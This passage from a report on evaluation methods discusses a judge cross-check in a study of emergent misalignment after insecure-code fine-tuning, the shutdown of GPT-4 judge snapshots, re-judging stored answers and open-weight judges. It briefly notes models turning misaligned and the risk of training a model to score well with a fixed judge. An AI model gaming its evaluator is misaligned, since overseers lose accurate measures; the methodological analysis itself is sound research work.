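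The researchers then subtracted the average score for secure-code models from the average for insecure-code models. The difference was positive with both judges, but larger with Claude (+1.04) than with GPT-4.1-mini (+0.54). A score of 10 means fully aligned, so both judges rated the insecure-code models as more aligned on average, the opposite of the paper's main finding. The signs are easy to misread because a positive difference in the paper's main results means more misalignment.

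This does not refute the main finding. The 100 completions came from five models, including some without emergent misalignment, and the researchers chose them to include similar numbers of low, middle and high scores. They say the pooled difference should not be expected to show the effect. The difference may also be due to chance. If scores in such a sample have a standard deviation of about 3.5, each difference has a standard error of about 0.7.

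The check shows that the two judges rank completions similarly, but not that they would find the same effect in each model. A drop of three or four points, like DeepSeek's, would probably still appear with a different judge. Qwen's drop of about one point is less certain to. Better support comes from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. GPT-4o's misalignment rose by 19.5 percentage points on that test after training on insecure code, compared with 13.4 points on the researchers' own benchmark.

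### The end of the GPT-4 snapshots

Researchers can no longer repeat most of the original GPT-4 evaluations. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-1106-preview on 26 March 2026, citing declining use.

In a later email, which a user copied into the developer-forum thread *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the date for gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The email listed gpt-4-1106-preview again with the same date, though another post in the thread pointed out that this model had already disappeared in March. The October date may refer to customers' fine-tuned versions, since the email also lists fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.

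| Model | Role in evaluations | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Baseline for AlpacaEval 1 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | Baseline for Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | Judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, baseline for AlpacaEval 2 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | The model behind the plain name "gpt-4" | 23 October 2026 |
| o3-mini | Baseline for Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts | 23 October 2026 |
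| GPT-5 mini | Judge in Huang and colleagues' cross-check | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Judges in many later studies | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Default judge in Arena-Hard v2's code | 14 January 2027 |

The dates for the last three rows come from OpenAI's current list. The October shutdowns included the first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024. By mid-January 2027, less than a year after Huang and colleagues' paper appeared, all three judges they used in their cross-check will have been shut down.

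OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements for the models it shut down in March 2026, but GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 five weeks later. A group that switched to either model in March will therefore have to change judges again within ten months. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but few research groups are likely to pay for this just to repeat a benchmark.

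Losing a baseline model does little harm, because the benchmark needs only the model's stored answers. Losing the judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, does more harm, because researchers can no longer use it to score new models on the old scale or run new experiments on it, such as measuring how strongly it favoured its own text. They can still recalculate old win rates from published verdicts, apply a new length correction or collect human labels for the stored answers.

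### Re-judging stored answers

A new judge can grade old answers if the developers kept them. To compare a new method with an older one, researchers can have the new judge grade each model's answers from before and after training against the same stored baseline. The resulting scores can be compared with each other, but not with those in the older paper. If that paper released a win rate but no answers, the researchers need its trained model to generate new ones.

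The table from Huang and colleagues shows why scores from old and new judges should not be mixed. The new method scored 36.1% with GPT-4.1 as judge and 46.1% with GPT-5-mini. That ten-point difference is larger than the 8.8-point gain from training measured with GPT-4o-mini. If a paper compared the starting model's 33.1% from GPT-4o-mini with the trained model's score from GPT-4.1, the gain would appear to be 3.0 points. With the trained model's score from GPT-5-mini, it would appear to be 13.0 points.

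Researchers could try to convert new scores to the old scale using models that both judges have graded. If models that scored 20%, 30% and 40% with the old judge score 25%, 35% and 45% with the new one, a new model that scores 40% would get an estimated 35% on the old scale. This works only if the old judge would have treated the new model's style like that of the others, which nobody can check once the old judge is unavailable. If the old judge would have added five points for a layout that only the new model uses, the estimate is five points too low.

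Judging a training method rarely requires conversion, because what matters is the difference between the models before and after training, and re-judging both measures that directly. A new judge from an unrelated model family would also avoid the self-preference problem in AlpacaEval 2, but the baseline would still be outdated.

If the old and new judges agreed on a gain, that would show it did not depend on one snapshot of the judge. This would be weaker evidence than a repeated experiment, since the answers and prompts are the same. Generating new answers, ideally to new prompts, would also test whether the original result was luck.

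### Open-weight judges

Researchers can keep their own copy of an open-weight judge, which avoids the shutdown problem. To make its verdicts repeatable, they also need to record the judging prompt, the software settings and any compression of the model. Using an open-weight judge need not reduce quality, since Qwen2.5-72B ranked models about as well as GPT-4o in the study by Gera and colleagues.

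Family preference could be a bigger problem with open judges than with GPT-4, because researchers often test training methods on open models. *VC-Soup* used Llama 2, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3 and Llama 3, and Hahm and colleagues used Qwen2.5. A Qwen or Llama judge would therefore often grade models from its own family. Developers can also run an open judge as often as they like, which makes it easier to train a model to score well with it, either deliberately or by repeatedly selecting the versions it rates highest.

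A judge that is never replaced also falls behind the models it grades, so its verdicts become less informative even though they remain repeatable. A benchmark could limit this by replacing its judge at planned intervals and having the old and new judges grade the same stored answers and a human-labelled sample. With an open-weight judge, later researchers could extend that comparison to new models, which is no longer possible with GPT-4 Turbo.
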